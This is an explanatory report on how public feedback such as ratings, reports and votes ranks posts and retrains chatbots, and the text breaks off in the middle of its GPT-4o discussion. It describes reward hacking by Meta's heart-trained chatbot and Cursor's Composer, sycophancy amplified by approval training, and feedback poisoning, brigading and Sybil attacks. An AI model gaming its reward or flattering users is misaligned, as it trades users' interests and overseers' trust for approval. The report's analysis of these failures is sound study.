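# Public feedback as a signal for training and governing AI systems, and how it can be manipulated

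## What public feedback is and what it is used for

Public feedback is any reaction from ordinary users that a company collects and combines with other users' reactions. For example, a chatbot maker counts how often people approve of the chatbot's answers, and a video site counts how often people report a clip. Companies use these counts to decide which clip goes to the top of the page, how the next version of the chatbot will talk, or whether to keep a rule. Judgements from paid raters are not public feedback, although companies often use them for the same purposes.

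Most of the signals are familiar from daily life.

- A student asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, finds the explanation clear and presses the thumbs-up beneath it. A thumbs-down works the same way.
- A parent comes across a violent clip on a children's channel and files a report, picking "violence" from a menu of reasons.
- A customer writes to a shop that its chatbot has invented a refund policy. This is a complaint, and it includes an account of what went wrong.
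- A subscriber to a chatbot cancels and stops paying.
- A chatbot shows someone two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The click is a pairwise vote.
- A company publishes a draft rule, for instance that its chatbot should never offer a diagnosis, and invites people to vote for or against it.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an opinion that someone gives, such as a rating, a vote or a complaint. Implicit feedback is what a company infers from behaviour, such as a click, the time someone spends on a page, or a cancellation. Implicit feedback is plentiful because nobody has to remember to give it, but the company has to guess what it means because people usually aren't trying to communicate anything. A user who spends four minutes on an answer may have found it absorbing or impossible to follow.

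Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback in different places. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on heart emojis, and calls the hearts implicit. This report counts them as explicit, because a user who chooses a heart for a message is giving an opinion. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses "implicit" for feedback in what people type back to a chatbot, and reports that more than half of users' messages late in long conversations contain it. Those messages are borderline cases, since the user is expressing a view without rating anything.

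Mouse and eye movements can help predict which chatbot answers people prefer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded these movements in 59 crowd workers as they read chatbot answers. A program using the recordings predicted the workers' preferences correctly 64% of the time, compared with 55% using the text alone. The workers were paid to take part, so the study leaves open how well a company could gather this information from the public.

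### Voice and exit

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm, a school or a state lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve matters, which he called voice.

A company can't easily ignore customers who leave, because it loses their money, but it learns very little from their leaving. If 2,000 people cancel a chatbot subscription in the same week, they may dislike the new version, a rival may have cut its price, or the university term may have ended, and the cancellations look the same in the accounts. A complaint usually includes a reason. But writing one takes time and effort, while most of the benefit of any improvement goes to other customers. So many unhappy people never complain, and those who do are not necessarily typical of the rest.

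Exit can also weaken voice. One of Hirschman's examples was a declining public school. The parents who care most about teaching would also complain most effectively, but they are the first to move their children to a private school, so the school loses their criticism when it most needs it. Similarly, complaints about an online service may fall because the service improved or because the people who complained left. But a credible threat to leave gives a complaint more force. When people have no alternative, they can only complain or put up with the service, so a low cancellation rate is weak evidence that they are satisfied.

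The thumbs-down fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is voice, since it expresses the user's displeasure to the company. Pressing the button takes almost no effort, but it leaves out the user's reason, which is most of what made complaints informative. Companies can recover some of the reason from the surrounding conversation, which can run to several pages. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a help page for ChatGPT users, the company may train its models on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for its chatbot Claude, under which the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years.

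### Where the signal goes

One person's feedback is rarely enough to decide anything, so a company needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines many people's feedback into one score, ranking or decision. Examples are a majority vote and the percentage of ratings that are thumbs-up. The result can be used to produce a ranking, train a model or make a decision about a rule.

Social networks and online shops rank posts and products partly by how earlier users reacted to them. Public leaderboards rank rival chatbots by visitors' votes between pairs of answers, and companies compare draft versions of their own models in much the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a release, the company tests a new version on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers,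 and their patterns of use. In all these cases, feedback affects which model or post people see without changing the model itself.

Training on feedback changes how the model behaves towards everyone, including people who never gave any. Complaints can be used for training as well as ratings. For example, OpenAI may use conversations with its support desk to improve its models if the user's settings allow training.

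Feedback can also change a rule, such as a site's policy on violent clips or a written principle that a chatbot should follow. It can do so directly, when people vote on the wording, or indirectly, when managers read complaints and cancellation figures and decide to drop a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both experimented with asking the public about the rules for their models. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) discusses those experiments as an alternative to feedback buttons, which it criticizes for letting users comment on an answer but not on what the system is for. That criticism is fair for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and better ways of combining the ratings would not remove the limitation.

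### Why companies want it, and how it differs from paid rating

Companies usually teach a chatbot what people like by hiring raters to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one according to set criteria. Raters must be paid and their work takes time, while public feedback costs the company almost nothing per item and there can be an enormous amount of it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature named Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

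Public feedback also comes from real use, which may matter more than its price. Companies normally train models that carry out longer programming tasks, such as Cursor's Composer, in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions. Training on real users avoids the errors that come from simulating them. Cursor can collect reactions, adjust Composer and release the new version in about five hours.

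Paid raters work under different conditions. The company picks them, tells them what counts as a good answer, and assigns them answers to judge, whether or not those answers interest them. Han and colleagues argue that the resulting ratings reflect the preferences of the people who wrote the guidelines, which may not match what everyday users care about. That seems right, and it's the strongest argument for listening to users. But guidelines are also useful. A rater with time and a search engine can check a claim about tax law that the user who asked often knows too little to judge.

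Users also choose when to respond, and they usually don't. Han and colleagues found that about one in a thousand of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and they describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, meaning that some people give it in bad faith. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who examined ChatGPT's feedback features in 2023 and 2024, note that only people who have asked the chatbot a question can rate it, so a teacher who reads fifty chatbot-written essays but never uses the chatbot can't give feedback this way.

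### How a reward signal changes a model

A language model writes text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities that depend on a very large set of internal numbers. Training adjusts those numbers. OpenAI describes a stage of training in which the company gives the model a question, scores the model's answers, and then updates the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, is a number that rates how good an answer was without explaining why. If warm answers score slightly better than curt ones on average, the model will tend to become warmer over many updates, whether or not anybody at the company wanted that.

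Cursor's Tab gives a simple numerical case. Suppose the company wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues set the reward at 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

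0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, its expected reward is 0.15, so showing it is better than staying silent. At a 10% chance the expected reward is −0.15, and training pushes the model towards silence. (The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated.) The company chooses how much each reaction counts. If it changed the penalty for a rejection from −0.25 to −0.75, the threshold for showing a suggestion would rise from 25% to 50%, and the same user reactions would train a model that makes noticeably fewer suggestions.

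Tab can learn directly from reactions because programmers accept or reject its suggestions all day. A chatbot company that gets one heart per thousand messages has no record of whether users liked the other 999. Companies usually address this with a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict the reward for new answers. Meta's reward model reads a conversation and estimates the probability that the latest answer will get a heart. A reward model can score millions of answers that no human will read, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

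Preference tuning adjusts a trained model to make answers that people rated well more likely. Some methods work directly from people's judgements, while others use a reward model that predicts people's approval. A chatbot tuned with a reward model learns to score well on those predictions, including the mistaken ones.

### Turning pairwise votes into scores

Pairwise votes need an extra step, because a vote for A over B isn't yet a score for either. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise votes into one strength score per candidate. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

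P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. Take a = 1 and b = 0. The formula gives 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73, so A should win roughly 73 votes in 100. In practice the calculation runs the other way: a leaderboard starts from the 73 wins and 27 losses and looks for the strengths that fit them best. Only the gap matters. Strengths of 6 and 5 would fit just as well as 1 and 0.

The formula can also predict results for chatbots that nobody has compared. Say B also beats C in 73 votes out of 100, which puts C at −1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the formula predicts that A would beat C about 88% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore rank a hundred chatbots without collecting votes on all 4,950 possible pairs. Reward models often learn by the same formula, applied to two answers to one question instead of two chatbots. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers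 raters preferred score suitably higher than the ones they rejected.

Bradley-Terry has to assume that a single number can capture each candidate's strength. If most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of strengths will fit. The scores also don't show how opinion is divided. A result of 73 to 27 might come from voters who all lean mildly towards A, or from 73 people who love A and 27 who can't stand it, and Bradley-Terry assigns the same strengths in both cases. Other aggregation rules treat votes differently. The Borda count, for example, gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

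### Three ways the signal fails

Public feedback can measure the wrong thing, come from an unrepresentative group, or be dishonest. A company that sees only a number going up or down may not be able to tell these problems apart, but they need different fixes. Collecting ten times as many ratings won't help if the ratings measure the wrong thing, and checking that a real person owns every account won't add the views of people who don't give feedback.

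A feedback signal can measure the wrong thing even when every user takes part and is sincere. People press thumbs-up for answers they like, which may be false. Thumbs ratings can therefore favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, as OpenAI acknowledged after an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Implicit feedback has a similar problem. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer had begun to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward carried no penalty for code the model hadn't written. They had to change the reward to stop this.

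Even honest feedback can misrepresent users as a whole if those who respond differ from those who don't. This is called self-selection bias, because people decide for themselves whether to give feedback. For example, a company might have 1,000 users, of whom 900 mildly like a new version and 100 hate it. If 1% of the contented users and half of the angry ones rate it, the company receives 9 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. About 85% of the ratings are negative, even though 90% of users like the version.

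People can manipulate feedback in several ways. In brigading, real people coordinate their feedback to change a result, as when members of a forum agree to report the same video on the same evening. This overlaps with ordinary campaigning, since the members may mean what they say, but their reports mislead the company if it treats them as independent reactions. In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many accounts to pose as many people. In feedback poisoning, an attacker gives false feedback so that a model trained on it learns something the attacker chose. An attacker can combine these methods, for instance by running five hundred fake accounts that all press thumbs-up whenever a chatbot recommends a particular brand.

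## How reactions and reports become ranking weights

Social media companies rank posts by how they expect people to react, using a basic method called a weighted sum. When someone opens the app, a model estimates the chance that this person will like each candidate post, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Posts with higher totals appear nearer the top.

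X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to study because the company has published its formula and, more recently, the numbers that go into it. X (2026) gives this formula in the documentation for "For You", the feed that users see by default:

score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the probability that this viewer takes the action, and Σ means the sum over all actions. The documentation names 15 of them. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

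The May 2026 version of the code left out the weights, which X added on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists them. Social Media Today reports the same figures with the penalties rounded. Twitter published an earlier set in April 2023, and PostEverywhere, a social media software vendor, has collected those weights.

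| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | no such term | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (shared) | −43.2 |
| Mute | −74 (shared) | −58.8 |
| Block | −74 (shared) | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a single weight covered all negative feedback except reports. Even the 2023 figures varied. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, valued a reply at 27 retweets, twice the value in the table. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* mentions that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

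### A worked example

Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance (1 in 2,000) of reporting it. With the August 2026 weights, and ignoring all other actions, the score is

(0.10 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 5) − (0.0005 × 234) = 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.117 = 0.033

If the chance of a report rises to 0.07%, the last term becomes −0.164 and the total falls to about −0.014. The total reaches zero at roughly 1 report per 1,560 viewers. So a very small increase in the predicted chance of a report can outweigh all the predicted positive reactions to a post.

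A post with a negative total is still ranked. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, explains that X squeezes negative totals into a narrow band just above zero. These posts keep their order relative to each other but rank below every post with a non-negative score.

X then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, which would lower a score of 0.033 to about 0.025. It also marks down repeated posts by one author. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep at least 25%.

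The same post would have done better under the 2023 weights, even though the penalty for a report was larger then. Its score would have been 0.05 + 0.27 − 0.185, or about 0.136, and it would have stayed positive at a report probability of 0.07%. Replies counted for more relative to reports in 2023, when 27 replies offset one report, compared with 47 by August 2026. The order of posts depends on the relative sizes of the weights, since doubling every weight would leave it unchanged.

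The weight on replies strongly affects which kinds of posts do well. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of each for a political provocation. If a like is worth 0.5 and a reply 5, the photo scores 0.125 and the provocation 0.22, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo. If a reply were worth 1, the same viewer behaviour would put the photo ahead, by 0.105 to 0.06.

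### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

The report weight multiplies the probability that a given viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received, so one person's report doesn't directly lower the post's score for anyone else. Soon after the August release, people were claiming that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. According to Antipov, X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this.

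Reports need a large weight because they are rare. According to the engineers' comment, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023. With a weight of −0.5, the report would subtract only 0.00005 and have almost no effect on the score.

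In a system that ranks by this sum, however, one expected report does cancel out 468 expected likes. If X shows the post from the worked example to 10,000 people, all with the same probabilities, it should expect about 1,000 likes, 200 replies and 5 reports. At the August weights, these are worth 500, 1,000 and −1,170 points, for a total of 330, or 0.033 per viewer. So if the predictions are accurate, counting the actions afterwards gives the same average as predicting them beforehand.

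Because X predicts reactions instead of counting them, a sixth report lowers the post's score for another viewer only if it changes the model's prediction of what that viewer will do. If X counted reports, the sixth would lower the score by 234 points for everyone. Prediction also allows the same post to score 0.033 for one person and −0.014 for another who has often reported similar material.

This makes coordinated reporting less effective, though it's hard to say by how much. According to X's comments, as Antipov relays them, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and a negative reaction counts towards ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed. If fifty people follow a link from a group chat and report the post, they shouldn't do it much damage through the ranking model. But if fifty accounts report it after seeing it in their home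 feeds, they could train the model to predict that users like them tend to report such posts.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports could affect training, or the separate systems that handle moderation and safety, so Social Media Today goes too far when it says the penalties "will only apply to that viewer". Organised mass reporting usually targets moderation, where the formula offers no protection.

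X also uses real counts outside the weighted sum. In August it could lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who goes through each release with help from the chatbot Claude, puts the follower limit at 50,000 by December 2026 and reports that early likes help decide which new posts get the lift. If that's right, it may be easier for a group to promote a post with a burst of quick likes than to bury one with reports.

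### Facebook's five-point reactions

Facebook's emoji reactions show how much can depend on a ranking weight that looks harmless. In 2016 the company added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking system counted each of them as five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported this in The Washington Post from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed.

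A staff member warned early on that favouring controversial posts, including those that made users angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

Facebook lowered the weight in stages, cutting each reaction to the value of four likes in 2018, then cutting "angry" to zero and "love" and "sad" to two likes in September 2020. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their overall activity didn't fall. The last result is the most striking, because the usual defence of engagement weights is that people would use the product less without them.

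Facebook gave "love" reactions the same five points as "angry" ones, though people often tell this story as if it had singled out anger for a bonus. A 2020 document listed weekly totals of 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones, so at equal weights "love" contributed about 26 times as many points across the site.

That is a good objection to the claim that Facebook set out to promote anger, but a weaker defence of the weight itself, because ranking compares individual posts. A post predicted to draw 1,000 angry reactions got as much credit for them as another post got for 5,000 likes. By giving the reactions equal weights, Facebook treated each one as a sign that people wanted more of the same, which was often wrong for anger. Someone who clicks "angry" under a report of cruelty to animals may be glad to have read it or wish they had never seen it.

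### Replies and people's values

X has no angry button, but users can express anger in a reply. X's ranking formula gives a furious reply the same credit as a friendly one if the model assigns them equal probability.

A 2026 PNAS study by Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues examined whether X's ranking serves users' values. The researchers asked 715 X users about their values and compared the "Following" feed, which draws on accounts the user has chosen, with the "For You" feed. They described these values using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which in this version has 19 categories, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. In Stanford HAI's summary of the finding, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports a larger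 effect on Democrats.

Replies seem to be the main problem. Epstein told 404 Media that they made up only 6.8% of interactions, but that they were where the content people engaged with diverged from their values. The August weights suggest how such a small share could matter. If the other 93.2% of interactions were all likes, replies would still supply about 42% of the points (0.34 out of 0.81). The real mix also includes reposts, clicks and other interactions, so the true share will differ, but an uncommon signal can still have a lot of influence on a feed.

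The study supports the view that engagement is a poor guide to what people value, but it is weaker evidence about any single weight. "For You" includes posts by strangers, so a gap between the two feeds could come from the choice of candidate posts or from the predictions, as well as from the weight given to replies. The participants were volunteers, who may use X differently from other people. The study was also finished before X released the August weights, which may differ from those that produced the feeds it examined.

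A feed that doesn't match a person's values may still show them posts they want to see. Someone who cares about tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying, and a feed that matched their values perfectly would hide it. I expect most people want some posts like these, though probably fewer than a system that rewards arguments will give them.

One possible remedy is to lower the weight on replies, as X did between 2023 and 2026, but this also penalizes good conversations. A more selective approach is to stop counting replies to certain posts. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies to these posts don't count. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is, the label may miss an insult that provokes hundreds of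 replies without asking for any.

X has also built a measure it calls "negativity", which cuts the ranking scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they attract more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or unusually many link clicks. According to Mick's reading of the December code, the measure was switched off.

Platforms can also ask users directly what they want in their feeds. Facebook has "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

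### Who chooses the weights

The ranking model learns its probabilities from users' behaviour, but the company sets the weights. X's account of rare actions explains why a report needs a larger weight than a like, but not why the figure should be 234 rather than 150, or why muting an author should lower a post's score nearly twice as much as blocking them. These are judgements about how much one person's annoyance should count against another kind of interest, and users have no say in them.

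The weights also change often. In Mick's list, the weight for "not interested" goes from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes are exactly 10% each, and the last is almost exactly 5%. This looks like someone adjusting the weight by hand and checking the results, although an automatic procedure could produce the same pattern.

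The penalty for "not interested" fell relative to a like between August and December, although Mick describes it as having increased. X had raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the ratio between the two fell from 86 to 79. The penalties for mutes, blocks and reports hadn't changed, so they also fell relative to likes. The earlier example with a 0.07% chance of a report would now score about +0.007 if a reply is still worth 5. A post that ranked below everything in August would again compete with other posts, without any change in how people felt about it.

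Outsiders can now argue about these choices, and X's head of product, Keith Coleman, has said the company will consider code changes that the public submits. But commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted that X runs the code it published. Their doubt is reasonable, because users can download the ranking model and try it but can't check that the same weights produced their feed. Publication also helps people who want to manipulate the rankings, as the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023.

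X may be moving towards signals that are harder to fake with a click. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that the company is developing models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. The August formula already gave 0.004 points per second of predicted viewing, so by raw weight, 12.5 predicted seconds counted as much as a 10% chance of a like. Longer viewing doesn't always indicate approval, however, because people also linger over posts that appal them.

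Companies usually test a ranking weight by changing it for a sample of users and measuring whether they use the app more. Measuring activity alone isn't enough. When Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, activity stayed level, and researchers found a difference only when they looked at what people were seeing.

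## How thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings retrain a chatbot

Companies use ratings to retrain a chatbot in two ways. They can train it directly on the ratings, or they can use the ratings to train a reward model that predicts approval, then train the chatbot on those predictions, usually alongside other rewards.

### The direct route

Most preference tuning needs pairs of answers to the same question and a judgement about which is better, but a thumbs-up applies to only one answer and doesn't show what the user would have thought of another. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that works with such single labels. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

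Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a single rated answer, the KTO loss is

after a thumbs-up: loss = λ − λσ(β(r − z))

after a thumbs-down: loss = λ − λσ(β(z − r))

and training reduces the average over all the rated answers. The terms are:

- r is the natural logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability before training. It starts at 0 and rises as the answer becomes more likely.
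- z is the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved from its starting point in general.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At t = 0 it equals 0.5.
- β controls how soon the curve flattens out. The usual setting is 0.1.
- λ is the weight of the label. It is 1 by default, but thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs can have different weights.

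Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a particular short answer, and a user gives that answer a thumbs-up. Before training, r and z are both 0, so with the default settings the loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Raising the answer's probability to 3% makes r = ln(1.5) = 0.405, and the loss falls to 0.490. Lowering it to 1% makes r = −0.693, and the loss rises to 0.517. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the probability. After a thumbs-down, 3% gives a loss of 0.510 and 1% gives 0.483, so training lowers the probability. One rating among many thousands changes the model very little.

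The reference point, z, changes only the strength of the push. To estimate it, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each question with an answer to a different question and check whether the model has also become more likely to give these mismatched answers. If it has, z rises, and an answer whose probability has only risen along with the rest doesn't count as an improvement.

The push is strongest when r equals z and fades in both directions. Real answers contain hundreds of fragments, so r can get large. For example, if each of 300 fragments becomes 18% more likely, r is about 50. At that distance from z, the push from another thumbs-up is about 38 times weaker than at the start. It is equally weak when r is −50, which means the model has become much less likely to give an answer that somebody now approves of. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a strength, because such a label is often a mistake,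 but they acknowledge that the method can also ignore lessons that are correct but hard to learn.

When one kind of label is much more common, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends weighting the labels so that the thumbs-ups together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the thumbs-downs. With 90,000 thumbs-ups and 10,000 thumbs-downs, each thumbs-down should count six to nine times as much as a thumbs-up. For a goal like preventing toxic answers, the paper suggests giving the thumbs-downs more total weight than the thumbs-ups.

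In experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), KTO matched or beat a leading method that needs paired comparisons. On one model, it did so even with 90% of the positive examples removed. But most of the feedback came from research datasets of paired comparisons split into single labels, which are much tidier than the ratings users give in a live product.

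KTO also applies a thumbs-up to the whole answer, whichever part earned it. If a correct explanation begins with a compliment, training makes both more likely. Because every answer depends on the same internal numbers, compliments can also become more likely in answers to other questions.

### Feedback in what people type back

Few people press the buttons, so researchers have tried to extract labels from users' replies instead. "Great job!" counts as positive. Negative feedback includes rephrasing the question, pointing out a mistake (with or without a correction) and asking for something the answer left out.

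*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* studied user feedback in two public collections of conversations. The researchers used a language model to identify which replies contained feedback, then checked its results against their own reading of 108 full conversations. Of the messages the model flagged, 61% were feedback, but it found only 36% of the feedback messages in those conversations.

They then used KTO to train two small models on the labels. Vicuna-7B, already a competent chatbot, scored about the same as before on a set of short questions. On longer questions taken from real use, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral-7B started from a much lower level and mostly improved. Because the labels were so unreliable, it's hard to know how much of the disappointing result was due to the users and how much to the sorting.

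A reply contains more information than a thumbs-down, so the researchers also used the content of people's complaints. They gave a stronger model the original answer and the complaint, asked it for a better answer, and trained the small models on the results. For comparison, they had the stronger model answer the original question without seeing the complaint. Using the complaint improved Vicuna's score on the short questions (from 6.53 to 6.68 with one collection and from 6.38 to 6.86 with the other) but lowered it on the long ones, from about 28 to about 24. One explanation they offer is that the long questions already stated what the user wanted. A model that has learned to guess what users want may follow clear instructions less closely.

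In one collection of user feedback, praise was a particularly poor guide for training. Many of the prompts that led to positive feedback came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its own rules and praised it when it did. Training on that praise would teach the model to comply with such requests more often.

### The indirect route: mixing approval with other rewards

A company that trains on predicted approval will usually want to reward other qualities too, such as accuracy and safety. The simplest way to combine these rewards is a weighted sum, which social networks also use to rank posts. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.10 for predicted approval, a gushing one scores 0.75 and 0.30, and both score 0.90 for safety. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and 0 on approval, the plain answer wins by 0.83 to 0.795. Adding a weight of 0.1 on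 approval narrows its lead to 0.84 against 0.825. If that weight is 0.3, the gushing answer wins by 0.885 to 0.86.

Han and colleagues tried those weights in 2025, in the Meta experiment with heart emojis. (They applied each reward to its own set of questions, so the real procedure differed a little from my sum.) They preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts better predicted whether someone would come back. When the share of answers that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This is only a correlation, and people who were going to like the chatbot anyway may both give more hearts and stay longer.

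The reward model learned from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to score highly on this reward model, so the test couldn't show whether its predictions would stay accurate once Meta did.

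Han and colleagues then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 0.1% of answers | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | up 9.7% | down 4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | up 28% | down 16% | 2.8% |

The method clearly increased hearts, though from a very low base. Per million prompts, the aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts and the baseline about 1,000. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one enthusiastic user can send dozens of prompts.

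The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The reward model picked up this pattern, and the chatbot learned to exploit it. The aggressive version said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and said it again when the user typed more. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

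The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model tended to give appropriate refusals lower scores because people seldom heart a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to maintain safety, but the safety score still fell somewhat in both versions. The paper's introduction nonetheless describes helpfulness and safety as maintained. That is at best a fair summary of the moderate version, and it is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in the aggressive version's helpfulness score.

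The paper recommends trying several weights and stopping before the hacking becomes visible. It also suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it otherwise. That seems better than adding the two scores, since enough charm can then always make up for a worse answer, but the idea had not been tested.

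### Why approval favours agreement

Saying goodbye too often is silly and easy to spot, but sycophancy is more serious because the user may never notice it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on a learned reward makes sycophancy worse.

Imagine a user who states a false belief, and a model that would originally agree in a share p of its answers. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales everything to add up to 100%. If the factor averages a for answers that agree and c for answers that correct the user, the new share of agreeing answers is

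pa / (pa + (1 − p)c)

With p = 20%, a = 1.5 and c = 1, agreement rises to about 27%. With p = 0.1%, the same reward raises it only to 0.15%, so training has little agreement to amplify in a model that is already confident of the facts. Training harder increases the factors most for the highest-scoring answers, so a few very appealing answers that agree with the user can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

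This applies to paid raters as well as the public, since both may prefer to hear that they are right. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models often did favour agreement, and the gap in reward between answers that agreed and answers that didn't predicted whether sycophancy would go up or down. The researchers propose reducing the reward for agreeing answers just enough to stop sycophancy from rising, which would leave the model with whatever sycophancy it started with.

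### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic after training on ratings is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

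According to OpenAI's account of 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

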